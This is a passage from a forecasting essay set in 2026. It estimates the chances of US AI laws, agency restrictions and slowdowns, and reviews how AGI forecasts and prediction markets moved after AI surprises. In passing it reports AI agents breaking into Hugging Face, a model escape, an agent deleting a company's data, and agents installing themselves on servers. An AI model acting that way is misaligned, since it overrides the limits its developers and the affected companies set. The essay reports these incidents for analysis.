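The essay's explanation is that it matters who announces an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic announced the summer's break-ins themselves and stressed how serious they were. Small security firms announced the Mexican attacks, and only specialist outlets covered JadePuffer. Anthropic disclosed the Mythos escape deep inside a 244-page system card.

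This fits most of the cases, but GTG-1002 counts against it. Anthropic announced it prominently, and the attention still led to almost nothing. A well-known source may get an incident noticed without getting anyone to act. Hugging Face's own announcement isn't a fair test, because OpenAI's admission five days later added both the most surprising fact and a more famous name.

A simpler explanation also accounts for the response to GTG-1002. When foreign spies or criminals misuse a model, American officials see a familiar problem with a culprit they can't reach. After the breach, they had a company in San Francisco to write to, possible violations of laws they already enforce, and an American victim. The fifteen attorneys general could act without waiting for Congress. If this explanation is right, officials will respond quickly the next time a domestic developer is responsible for an incident,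 even if it does less damage than a foreign attack they ignored.

The essay also overstates how completely the earlier warnings failed. By most accounts, the Mythos announcement moved the White House more than the breach did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the breach might not prompt regulation on its own, but that it came only months after Mythos had alarmed the same officials. If that is right, the ignored incidents may have helped too, and it is a mistake to ask which single one "broke through". Forecasters should also consider that companies control much of the news about incidents. If companies became less willing to publicise their own failures, policy could slow down even while incidents increased.

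### Probabilities for the next one and three years

The forecasts below run from 5 December 2026 to the same date in 2027 and in 2029. All are illustrative.

A binding US statute here means a federal law that places new safety duties on developers of advanced AI. The historical rate, including forgotten data breaches, is 20% within one year and 40% within three. The table adjusts this rate for three features of this case by multiplying the odds.

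| Step | Within 12 months | Within 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Historical rate | 20% | 40% |
| Bills already written (odds × 1.5) | 27% | 50% |
| More incidents likely (odds × 1.2, then × 1.5) | 31% | 60% |
| President opposed to regulation (odds × 0.4, then × 0.8) | 15% | 55% |

In the last two rows, the first multiplier applies to the 12-month forecast and the second to the 36-month one. The multiplier for written bills is modest because many of the historical accidents that led to laws also had a proposal waiting. Presidential opposition matters much more in the first year. Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. His term ends in January 2029, so the 36-month forecast includes more than ten months of the next president's term. Industry also has a reason to want a federal law if it replaces state ones. Anthropic circulated a draft that would override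 some state laws. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged that draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A weak law would still count here, so 55% is not the probability of strong regulation.

Little of that 55% comes from the breach itself. The estimate from the historical cases, after correcting for selection, is that an accident has a 14% chance of causing a law that would not otherwise pass. If that estimate applies here, the probability without the breach would be 1 − 0.45/0.86, or about 48%.

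An agency restriction is a binding order from a federal or state executive body that stops or limits the testing, release or use of an advanced model. Letters, subpoenas and voluntary pledges don't count. The historical rate of such restrictions within a year is 86%, but AI developers in the United States have no dedicated regulator. The June export controls show that the government can improvise, but also that it may prefer to negotiate afterwards. A reasonable forecast is a 50% chance of a restriction within 12 months and 80% within 36 months. The LEAP expert panel gave a 50% chance by 2030 for a narrower event, a restriction on a model's initial release. Someone who puts a lot of weight on the panel's forecast might lower the 36-month figure to 65%.

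A mandatory slowdown means a binding US rule that limits the growth of AI capabilities, or halts frontier training for at least a month, at more than one company. Halts are rare after software and data accidents, at about 8%. The most visible route is the SAFE AI Act, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. To slow anyone down by December 2029, Congress would have to pass it by June 2028, while Trump is still in office. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a statute by then, a 30% chance that it includes the power to limit growth, and a 40% chance that officials use the power in time:

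0.25 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 3%

Emergency orders after a much worse incident, or an agreement with China, might add another 7 percentage points, for a total of about 10%. For the next 12 months, an estimate of 2% seems high enough. An agreement would be difficult because the technology each country would need to check the other's training runs is still in development.

| Outcome | 12 months | 36 months | Would raise it | Would lower it |
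|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding US statute | 15% | 55% | Trump endorses a specific bill; more Republicans sponsor one | The accord's audits go smoothly; the parties split again over state laws |
| Agency restriction | 50% | 80% | An agent sold to the public attacks an outsider; a company ignores the accord | A court rejects the use of export controls on AI models |
| Mandatory slowdown | 2% | 10% | An agent causes deaths; the US and China agree on inspections | Companies drop their support once a proposal would cost them money |

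Some of the news that gets the most attention should change these forecasts very little. If the new House passes an AI safety bill in 2027, the 12-month forecast should rise only from 15% to 23%. House passage would be certain if a statute were on the way, but perhaps 60% likely even if none were, because Democrats could pass a bill without Republican votes, so the likelihood ratio is 1.67. An endorsement from Trump would raise the same forecast to 59%, if it were 80% likely with a statute on the way and 10% likely without one.

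## How forecasts moved after earlier AI surprises

AI forecasters have mostly underestimated progress, but they have sometimes overreacted to individual surprises. To correct for both habits, a forecaster should rely more on the measured trend and less on the latest announcement. The best evidence comes from short-run forecasts of test scores and company revenue, because we can compare them with what happened. We can't yet score forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a very wide range of things as well as people, but we can see how those forecasts moved.

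### The Metaculus record

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one, has asked since early 2020 when the first "weakly general" AI will become publicly known. To count, a single system has to handle the mathematics part of the SAT (a US college entrance exam), an old video game, ambiguous sentences and a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) recorded the sharpest fall in the forecast as it happened, and its readers' comments give some earlier dates. The rest of the table comes from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* and the blog post New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022).

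| Date of reading | Median date for weakly general AI | Recent news |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| August 2020 | 2032 | GPT-3 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | No comparable release |
| Early spring 2022 | October 2042 | |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | PaLM, Chinchilla, DALL-E 2 |
| 19 April 2022 | November 2032 | The same |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | Gato |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | ChatGPT, nine days old |
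| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | GPT-4 |

Forecast timelines shortened most sharply after the announcements of PaLM, a Google language model, and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model that clarified how performance depends on a model's size and training data. Most of the public never heard of these announcements. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* quotes forecasters who said that PaLM had removed their doubt about whether models would keep improving as they got larger.

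Alexander also accuses Metaculus users of overreacting. They cut about 20 years from their date for weakly general AI after GPT-3, put 15 of them back "for approximately no reason", then cut even more after papers that confirmed what people already suspected. The reversals show that something went wrong, but the cut after GPT-3 may have been an improvement. If weakly general AI arrives anywhere near the dates forecast since 2022, then 2032 was a better forecast than 2047, and the mistake was to discount GPT-3 during a year without a dramatic release.

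ChatGPT amazed the public but hardly moved the median forecast on Metaculus. The median was March 2029 in early July 2022 and October 2027 just after the launch, so ChatGPT can account for a shift of at most 17 months. Alexander judged that neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 affected the date very much, which is fair on a chart that covers decades. But the expected wait shrank from almost five years in December 2022 to less than three in the spring of 2023, which is a big change for anyone making plans.

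In the summer of 2022, Katja Grace asked several hundred AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT met five that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. In the next year's survey, the median date for machines that beat humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than before, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Metaculus users had less to react to when ChatGPT came out, because they had done most of their updating in April 2022.

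### Why a crowd's median lags

A forecast stays on a site like Metaculus until its owner changes it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, admitted in a comment quoted by Alexander that he had not updated his forecast on this question for two years. He revised it in April and May 2022, mostly because he had thought the question through again. He added that dramatic events often prompt people to do this, so an update can coincide with an event that did little to cause it.

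Suppose the forecasts in a crowd are spread evenly from 2030 to 2050, and some piece of news would lead every member to move five years earlier. If a share q of them, chosen at random, has come back to the site, then:

median = 2040 − 5q

If a quarter of the remaining members return each month, the median falls to late 2038 after one month, early 2037 after three and late 2035 after six. The chart shows half a year of steady decline even though each member changed their mind only once, and by the full amount.

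New members can also move a median. Basil Halperin pointed out in a comment on Leong's post that the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month. If all 70 newcomers gave earlier dates than the old median, the new median would fall at the 38th percentile of the original group's forecasts, even if nobody in that group had changed their forecast. The date can also move quickly. New Savanna's log has it moving from November to June 2032 in under three hours on 19 April 2022, a change unlikely to reflect new information about AI.

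### A run of small moves or one jump

A forecaster's expected upward and downward revisions should balance, so a forecaster who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that each was too small, while repeated reversals suggest that they were too large. After a single revision of the right size, later ones should be about equally likely to go in either direction.

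A short run of forecast changes in the same direction is weak evidence, since four changes in a row will all go the same way one time in eight by chance. A run in a crowd forecast is even weaker evidence, because it can happen when forecasters are slow to return to the site and update. It's better to look at individual forecasters, or at surveys that question the same people twice.

People can also mistake a sudden jump in forecasts for a steady trend. In the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023), one reader fitted a straight line to forecasts on a harder Metaculus question, which also requires robotic skills. The forecast date had been getting earlier by 5.5 years per year, and extending the line put AGI in October 2025. Using only forecasts from 2022 onward put it at 31 October 2023. Another commenter replied that the same data fitted one steep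 drop in early 2022 and not much change since.

Later forecasts supported the second reading. The median for the harder question was October 2031 in the spring of 2023, according to The Decoder, and July 2031 at the start of 2025. A forecaster who had moved their date several more years earlier to correct for the supposed drift would have ended up far from the 2025 median.

Forecasts can legitimately drift toward later dates. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in each year will always have a median about 13.5 years away, so their date moves one year later for every year AGI doesn't arrive. Alexander found that experts' dates for Grace's milestones had slipped by a median of three years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and treated this as a sign that people pick a comfortable number of years from now instead of a fixed date. Some of that slippage could be justified, but not all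 of it was, because the experts gave future dates for some milestones that AI had already reached.

### What the scored forecasts got wrong

In the summer and autumn of 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to what AI achieved.

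| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four results depended on the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large forecasting error than to four separate ones. The participants overestimated progress in two other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost far less in 2024 than it did, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Forecasters therefore shouldn't apply the correction for AI to technology as a whole.

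Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, so it is a poor guide to AI. Agreement among forecasters was also no sign of accuracy. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters' dates for advanced AI converged during the tournament while the experts' dates spread out, yet the superforecasters predicted the AI results less accurately.

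Forecasts for 2025 were much better. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people run from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Most respondents had signed up through an AI newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
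|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 matches a reference solution by a human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
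| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

In two of the worst misses, on hacking and revenue, respondents started from figures that were already out of date. The US government's AI safety institute had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45% on Cybench, but the survey's organisers didn't know that and told respondents the record was 35%. The companies' revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Respondents who tripled that figure would still have forecast only $19 billion, which was too low because revenue grew almost fivefold. Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. Only 58% of the ranges they gave an 80% chance of containing the answer did contain it.

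OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024, while the survey was under way. The model reportedly scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%. The median forecast was about 30 percentage points below the eventual result among respondents who answered before the announcement, and about 10 points above it among those who answered afterwards. The forecast therefore rose by roughly 40 points when 30 would have been right, but this overreaction still left it much closer to the result than no change would have.

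Forecasters overshot partly because OpenAI's 24% was an internal result, and Epoch AI later measured o3 at 18.7%. The forecasts before and after the news also came from different groups of people, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the news. A rule based on this one case would be to update about three quarters as much as a dramatic result seems to warrant.

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and things they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd himself had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September. Another mathematics forecast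 was even further off. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, but Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd chose which forecasts to examine, and the 18 months cover a single period of fast progress, so anyone who expected the average pace would have underestimated it. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect little effect on GDP or employment by now.

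Todd's review explains that his forecasts often fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. If METR's time horizons double every seven months, AI can handle tasks 3.3 times as long after a year, compared with 8 times as long if they double every four months. A forecaster unsure which trend would hold might reasonably predict a factor of 5 and be wrong either way. The mistake would be to keep predicting 5 once the data favoured 8. Todd reports having corrected this by the end of 2025.

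### The AI 2027 authors change direction twice

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland co-wrote AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They have kept unusually good records of their median forecasts. The first five rows below come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

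| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier |

Early in 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecasts in opposite directions while working on the same project. Kokotajlo pushed his timeline later because he was convinced by a new argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work. The project's models predicted superhuman coders by 2027 or 2028, which was sooner than Lifland had expected, so Lifland moved to an earlier date.

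From the summer, both moved their forecasts later, largely because of changes to their own modelling. Lifland cited corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that a revised model then added a year or two by accounting for new research ideas getting harder to find. Correcting a model can justify a large change in a forecast without any news about AI. Several newspapers made the change look bigger than it was by comparing the forecasters' old most likely year, 2027, with their new medians.

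Forecasts reversed direction on 2 April 2026, when Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measure, and recent models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Coding agents had also become far more popular, and Anthropic's Claude Code was earning at a rate of $2.5 billion a year by February.

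Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, and he reduced that to one year. The lower requirement takes log₂(3), or 1.58, fewer doublings in task length to reach. In a simple extrapolation with four months per doubling, that moves the forecast about six months earlier, which is a third of his whole shift.

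That third is the easiest to question because Opus 4.6 was also one of the new models in the time-horizon data, so its skill could count twice, once in the trend and once in the lower requirement. Lowering the requirement is justified only if the model was more useful than its measured time horizon suggests. Lifland's forecast moved just as far without this change, which makes the overall direction more convincing.

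Lifland's median for superhuman coders was 2030 in April 2025, and his median for the similar Automated Coder milestone was back at mid 2030 a year later. The outside forecasters at FutureSearch moved only from 2032 to 2031, according to their *AI 2027 Update* (2026). This doesn't show that FutureSearch had the better date, although its small revision looks wise now that Lifland's median has returned to about where it started.

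Wider opinion shifted in the same way. During 2025, the Metaculus forecast for its harder AGI question moved from July 2031 to November 2033. Reasoning models had proved good at mathematics and code but poor at booking a flight, and analysts thought most of their gains came from longer, more expensive reasoning. After Claude Opus 4.5 was released, programmers began giving it whole projects.

Meanwhile, measured progress was fairly steady. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in early July, notes that Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, with no slump in late 2025. Wiblin also concludes that longer thinking had mattered less than people believed. Someone who followed only the index would have avoided both swings but missed whatever it doesn't measure, such as reliability in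 messy work.

### Asking the same people twice

In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked its panel how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, so changes in the panel's membership don't affect the comparison. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

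Nine months of rapid progress had changed most people's answers only modestly. Some 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% (about 40 people) raised it by more than a point and 11% (about 29) lowered it by more than a point. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time. However, one point on the scale separates electricity from agriculture, so people could change their minds quite a lot and still count among the 74%. They may also have less reason to revise a forecast for 2040 than one for next year.

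A short-run question in the same survey gives clearer evidence that forecasts moved too little. When it opened on 20 April, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. METR's time horizons had doubled at that rate before mid-2024, but had been doubling every four months since. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

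### What carries over to an incident

Nearly all of these surprises were about capability, where forecasters can check their forecasts against the current doubling time. No comparable data series exists for propensity, and government responses are too rare to form a trend.

Forecasters who underestimate AI progress may overestimate the political response to it. Respondents to the 2025 survey underestimated AI's hacking scores by 20 points, but their forecast for the share of Americans who would call technology the country's top problem was about three times the actual figure. Some had expected job losses and safety fears to raise that share sharply. This is limited evidence, since it comes from one question in a year without an incident like the Hugging Face breach, but it is a reason not to assume that people who expect AI capabilities to advance too slowly also expect regulation to come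 too slowly.

An incident also prompts people to revisit forecasts they haven't updated for months. Someone who last updated in February 2026 and returned after the breach would also have had to consider Mythos, METR's new results and the jump in revenue. If their timeline then shortened by a year, the breach might explain only a few weeks of that change.

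## How forecasts and prediction markets moved after July 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its timelines on 16 August 2026, less than four weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. The new timelines were slightly shorter than April's, but the breach was not one of the reasons. Prediction markets are less informative because most of the dated prices for AI incidents and AI laws come from before July. Those prices provide a baseline but don't measure a reaction. One market fell 21 points in about three weeks without any such incident, so a later move wouldn't necessarily be due to the breach.

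### A timeline update that left the breach out

The AI Futures Project had used METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, but nobody knows which time horizon an Automated Coder would need. In August the team added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and one based on the leading company's revenue. All three gave similar dates, which made the team somewhat more confident.

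The speed-up method got the most weight. In its simplest form, the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made these programmers twice as fast, that the Automated Coder would correspond to about 20 times, and that each doubling takes five months. The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives about May 2028, close to the mid-2028 median Kokotajlo published in April. The full model gives earlier dates because it allows growth to accelerate as AI takes over more of the coding.

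The starting figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April, estimated their own speed-up at about 4 times. A METR study measured only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low. If the true figure is 4, the same calculation gives September 2027, and if it is 1.2, May 2029. The breach gave a well-informed forecaster reason to move their date by perhaps ten days to five weeks, which is hard to see next to the 20-month gap between those two dates.

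None of the three methods uses the breach as an input. The update comes closest when grading an old prediction about company security, where the team remarks that OpenAI and Anthropic are not yet secure against current AI agents. That remark affected a grade but no dates, probably in part because the hacking skill was already known by then. Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were already far above the earlier trend on an Epoch AI index.

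One argument in the update could also make the breach a reason to forecast a *later* Automated Coder. One of the forecasters thought alignment might become the bottleneck, because a company can't replace its engineers with agents it doesn't trust. Alignment problems had already reduced the measured speed-up, so the trend partly reflects them. But if alignment improves more slowly than technical skill, the trend could flatten.

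The team also clarified that all its dates now assume no policy delay, so the prospect of a new law can't move them. Its earlier documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for political and other non-technical delays, although some forecasters had been leaving them out. This makes the comparison with April slightly unfair, since a forecaster who allowed for some delay then would get an earlier date in August just by excluding it.

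A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that parts of Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, even though his timelines were described as "slightly shorter." His chance of AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%, and his single most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028. These changes are consistent with shorter timelines because a forecaster's distribution narrows as they become more confident, so the chance of a very early date can fall even while the median moves earlier.

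Kokotajlo did react strongly that summer to the letter in which laboratory employees asked the US government to prepare for a possible slowdown. According to Astral Codex Ten's paraphrase, he thought the letter made a good plan for superintelligence significantly more likely, which raised his estimate of humanity's chance of survival by a single-digit number of percentage points. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose survival is 70% likely with an international agreement to slow down and 30% likely without one. If the letter raises the chance of an agreement from 10% to 20%, the overall chance of survival rises from 34% to 38%.

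That calculation includes no dates. A leading forecaster did change his mind after the summer's events, but about survival rather than timelines. OpenAI had admitted the breach only about a week before the letter. The breach may have influenced the letter, and so could have indirectly changed his estimate of survival.

Another reader of the same blog reported that Metaculus's median date for AGI was February 2033 on 4 September. If this is the harder of the site's two AGI questions, the median was nine months earlier than at the end of 2025. Mythos and METR's new time horizons also appeared in those eight months, so the two readings can't isolate the breach's effect.

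### What the markets were betting on

Manifold uses play money, Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, and Metaculus collects forecasts without any betting. On the three betting sites, a price of 25 cents per dollar of payout corresponds roughly to a 25% chance.

In Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, people bet on whether an AI system would cause more than $100 million in damage in 2026 by acting in ways its developers did not intend. The price was 22% in April and 25% in May, when 26 people had traded. The breach was clearly a loss of control, but nobody has reported damage anywhere near $100 million, so it could only be evidence about whether a costlier one would follow later in the year.

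Such a price ought to fall as the deadline gets closer. If 25% was right in mid-May and the risk was spread evenly over the rest of the year, the price should have dropped to about 18% by 21 July and 3% by 5 December, provided no incident occurred. A price still at 25% on 22 July would have been about seven points higher than expected after two months without an incident. The fall should be a bit slower than this, because an incident from early 2026 also counts if it comes to light before the year ends.

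The PocketOS deletion suggests that an agent with the wrong permissions at a much larger company might do $100 million in damage with a single command, even if it weren't autonomous enough to install itself permanently on unsecured servers. One trader found it hard to imagine such a costly loss of control by an AI without that much autonomy.

Manifold's *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* has narrower criteria than its title suggests. To resolve YES, it needed a single event that directly made several major AI organisations turn sharply towards alignment research, with at least two from a list of six that includes OpenAI, Google and Meta but not Anthropic. By 20 October, OpenAI had paused one stage of training for two weeks, and Google and Meta had signed a White House accord about audits. On a strict reading that means NO, although the market's creator kept the right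 to settle ambiguous cases in the spirit of the question. The breach could still have persuaded many people if the market resolves NO, because the rules count changes of direction by companies, not the concerns of more than 1,000 employees.

An earlier copy of the Manifold page shows the warning-shot price at 16% in April 2025, and by that December it had risen to 18%. If the estimated monthly risk had stayed the same, the price should have fallen to about 9%, because the market had eight fewer months to run. Only two people had joined the market in that time, so it seems more likely that hardly anyone was paying attention than that traders had doubled their estimate of the monthly risk.

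Two forecasts about stolen model weights cover different events, so the gap between them is not a sign of relief after the investigations. In May, the price was 41% in Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…*, which covers thefts from four companies by any attacker. In September, 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…* gave a 7% chance that the agents in the breach would be confirmed to have taken OpenAI's weights. The Metaculus question was written after the breach, so it has no earlier value to compare with.

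The remaining markets concern the US government. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* lists a Polymarket contract, and its *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* lists a similar one on Kalshi. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* counts either a law or an executive order, if it puts a new safety requirement on a private company. Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* and *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* followed the June order against Anthropic's models.

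| Event | Site | Latest dated price | Participation | Could the breach alone settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control costs over $100 million in 2026 | Manifold | 25%, May 2026 | 26 traders | Only if far larger losses came to light |
| Warning shot before 20 October 2026 | Manifold | 18%, December 2025 | 69 traders | Only if companies changed direction |
| A major laboratory announces stolen weights before 2027 | Manifold | 41%, May 2026 | 36 traders | Only if OpenAI announced such a theft |
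| Agents in the breach took OpenAI's weights | Metaculus | 7%, September 2026 | 14 forecasters | Yes, if confirmed before 2027 |
| AI safety bill becomes law by the end of 2026 | Polymarket, via ClearMarket | 9%, 3 June 2026 | About $99,000 traded in total | No |
| AI regulation becomes law by the end of 2026 | Kalshi, via ClearMarket | 17%, 3 June 2026 | About $7,100 traded in total | No |
| AI safety law or executive order in 2026 | Manifold | 26%, May 2026 | 34 traders | No |
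| More US models under export-control directives in 2026 | Manifold | 52%, June 2026 | 23 traders | No |
| Government restricts an OpenAI or xAI model before 2027 | Manifold | 40%, June 2026 | 5 traders | No |

All but one of these prices predate the breach, and the remaining one has no earlier price for comparison. Measuring a reaction would require prices from each site's trading history before and after a chosen date. The last two rows show how much government action traders already expected in June, when they were reacting to the order against Anthropic.

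### How to read a market's move

Analysts can avoid cherry-picking by choosing the time window before looking at the chart, because prices fluctuate enough to fit almost any story over some period. Possible starting points include Hugging Face's notice of the breach on 16 July, which named no culprit, and OpenAI's admission on 21 July. Traders in a market on regulation had little reason to react to the notice and much more to react to the admission, so the natural comparison is between prices on 20 and 22 July, with another reading a week later.

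The later reading matters because markets sometimes overshoot. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes an example from earlier in 2026, when the US government called Anthropic a "supply chain risk". On Ventuals, a site where people trade on private companies' future valuations, Anthropic's predicted value at its stock-market launch fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered completely within a day or two. Measuring only the first day's change would have shown a 14% loss and missed the recovery.

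The post concludes that the designation had no effect, but the Polymarket contract it cites in support shows only a partial recovery. The chance of Anthropic reaching a $500 billion valuation in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then rose to 83%, regaining half the loss. Either some of the damage lasted or this market was slower to correct than the first, and two markets are too few to tell which.

A longer window includes other news, such as the introduction of the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's admission. In its update of 4 August, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) listed other AI policy developments, including a one-year moratorium on data-centre permits in New York and the entry into force of the first major amendment to the EU's AI Act. Any market on AI regulation could have moved because of these events.

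On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties were preparing to introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Six days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the midterm elections as essentially shut. This news could have raised and then lowered the price of a contract on an AI safety law by 31 December within a week, without any new incident.

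Very little money could move the price of Polymarket's contract on an AI safety bill. The contract attracted 597 traders in all, according to Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, but on many days almost nobody traded it. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* shows it at 30% in mid-May with no trades in the previous 24 hours. Orrery also recorded a day in May when it fell seven points to 23% on about $151 of trading, with a caption suggesting that traders "may be reading new information". They may have been, but one person with $151 and a strong opinion would explain the drop equally well.

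*Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026) lists the same contract at 13% on 30 May, and it was at 9% on 3 June. If it had fallen that much in the three weeks after 21 July, the drop would have looked like proof that the breach had ended the prospects for regulation. Kalshi's contract also fell before the breach, from 32% in March, as listed in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, to 17% in early June.

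Manifold's markets can be even thinner. On the stolen-weights market, an automated trader reported that its bet of 78 units of play money had moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6%. The trader's estimate was 18%, but a casual visitor would have taken 41% as the crowd's opinion.

The gap between two sites gives a rough idea of how noisy these prices are. On 3 June, Polymarket's price was 9% and Kalshi's was 17% for nearly the same event. Buying YES on Polymarket and NO on Kalshi would have cost 92 cents and paid a dollar if both contracts settled the same way. Only $31 changed hands on Kalshi that day, so there were few traders to close the gap. Small differences in the rules may explain some of it, but I'd be cautious about drawing conclusions from a move of less than eight points in either market.

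A contract's price reflects only the outcomes its resolution criteria cover. Kalshi's contract pays out if a new law bans the creation of certain AI products, limits how companies train them, bars particular uses, or restricts cross-border trade in them. Independent audits and transparency reports are not on that list, so on a plain reading Congress could have passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act without triggering a payout. Someone who expected the breach to lead to an audit law therefore had no reason to buy the contract.

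Who applies the criteria also matters. Kalshi's staff check the Library of Congress, while Polymarket relies on a "consensus of credible reporting" and an outside system for settling disputes. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that people can manipulate Polymarket's process. Whether or not the allegation is true, when a ruling could go either way, the price partly reflects how traders expect it to go.

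For a move that has survived these checks, odds are a better measure than percentage points. A seven-point fall from 30% to 23% multiplies the odds by 0.70. The same fall from 9% to 2% multiplies them by 0.21, so it needs much stronger evidence.

### An expert panel and an automated dashboard

LEAP, the expert panel, could in principle measure the change in forecasts more cleanly, because it can ask the same people the same question twice. Its latest answers on catastrophic risk date from May and June, just before the breach. The Forecasting Research Institute was still using those answers as its human benchmark in September, so there are no answers from after the breach to compare them with.

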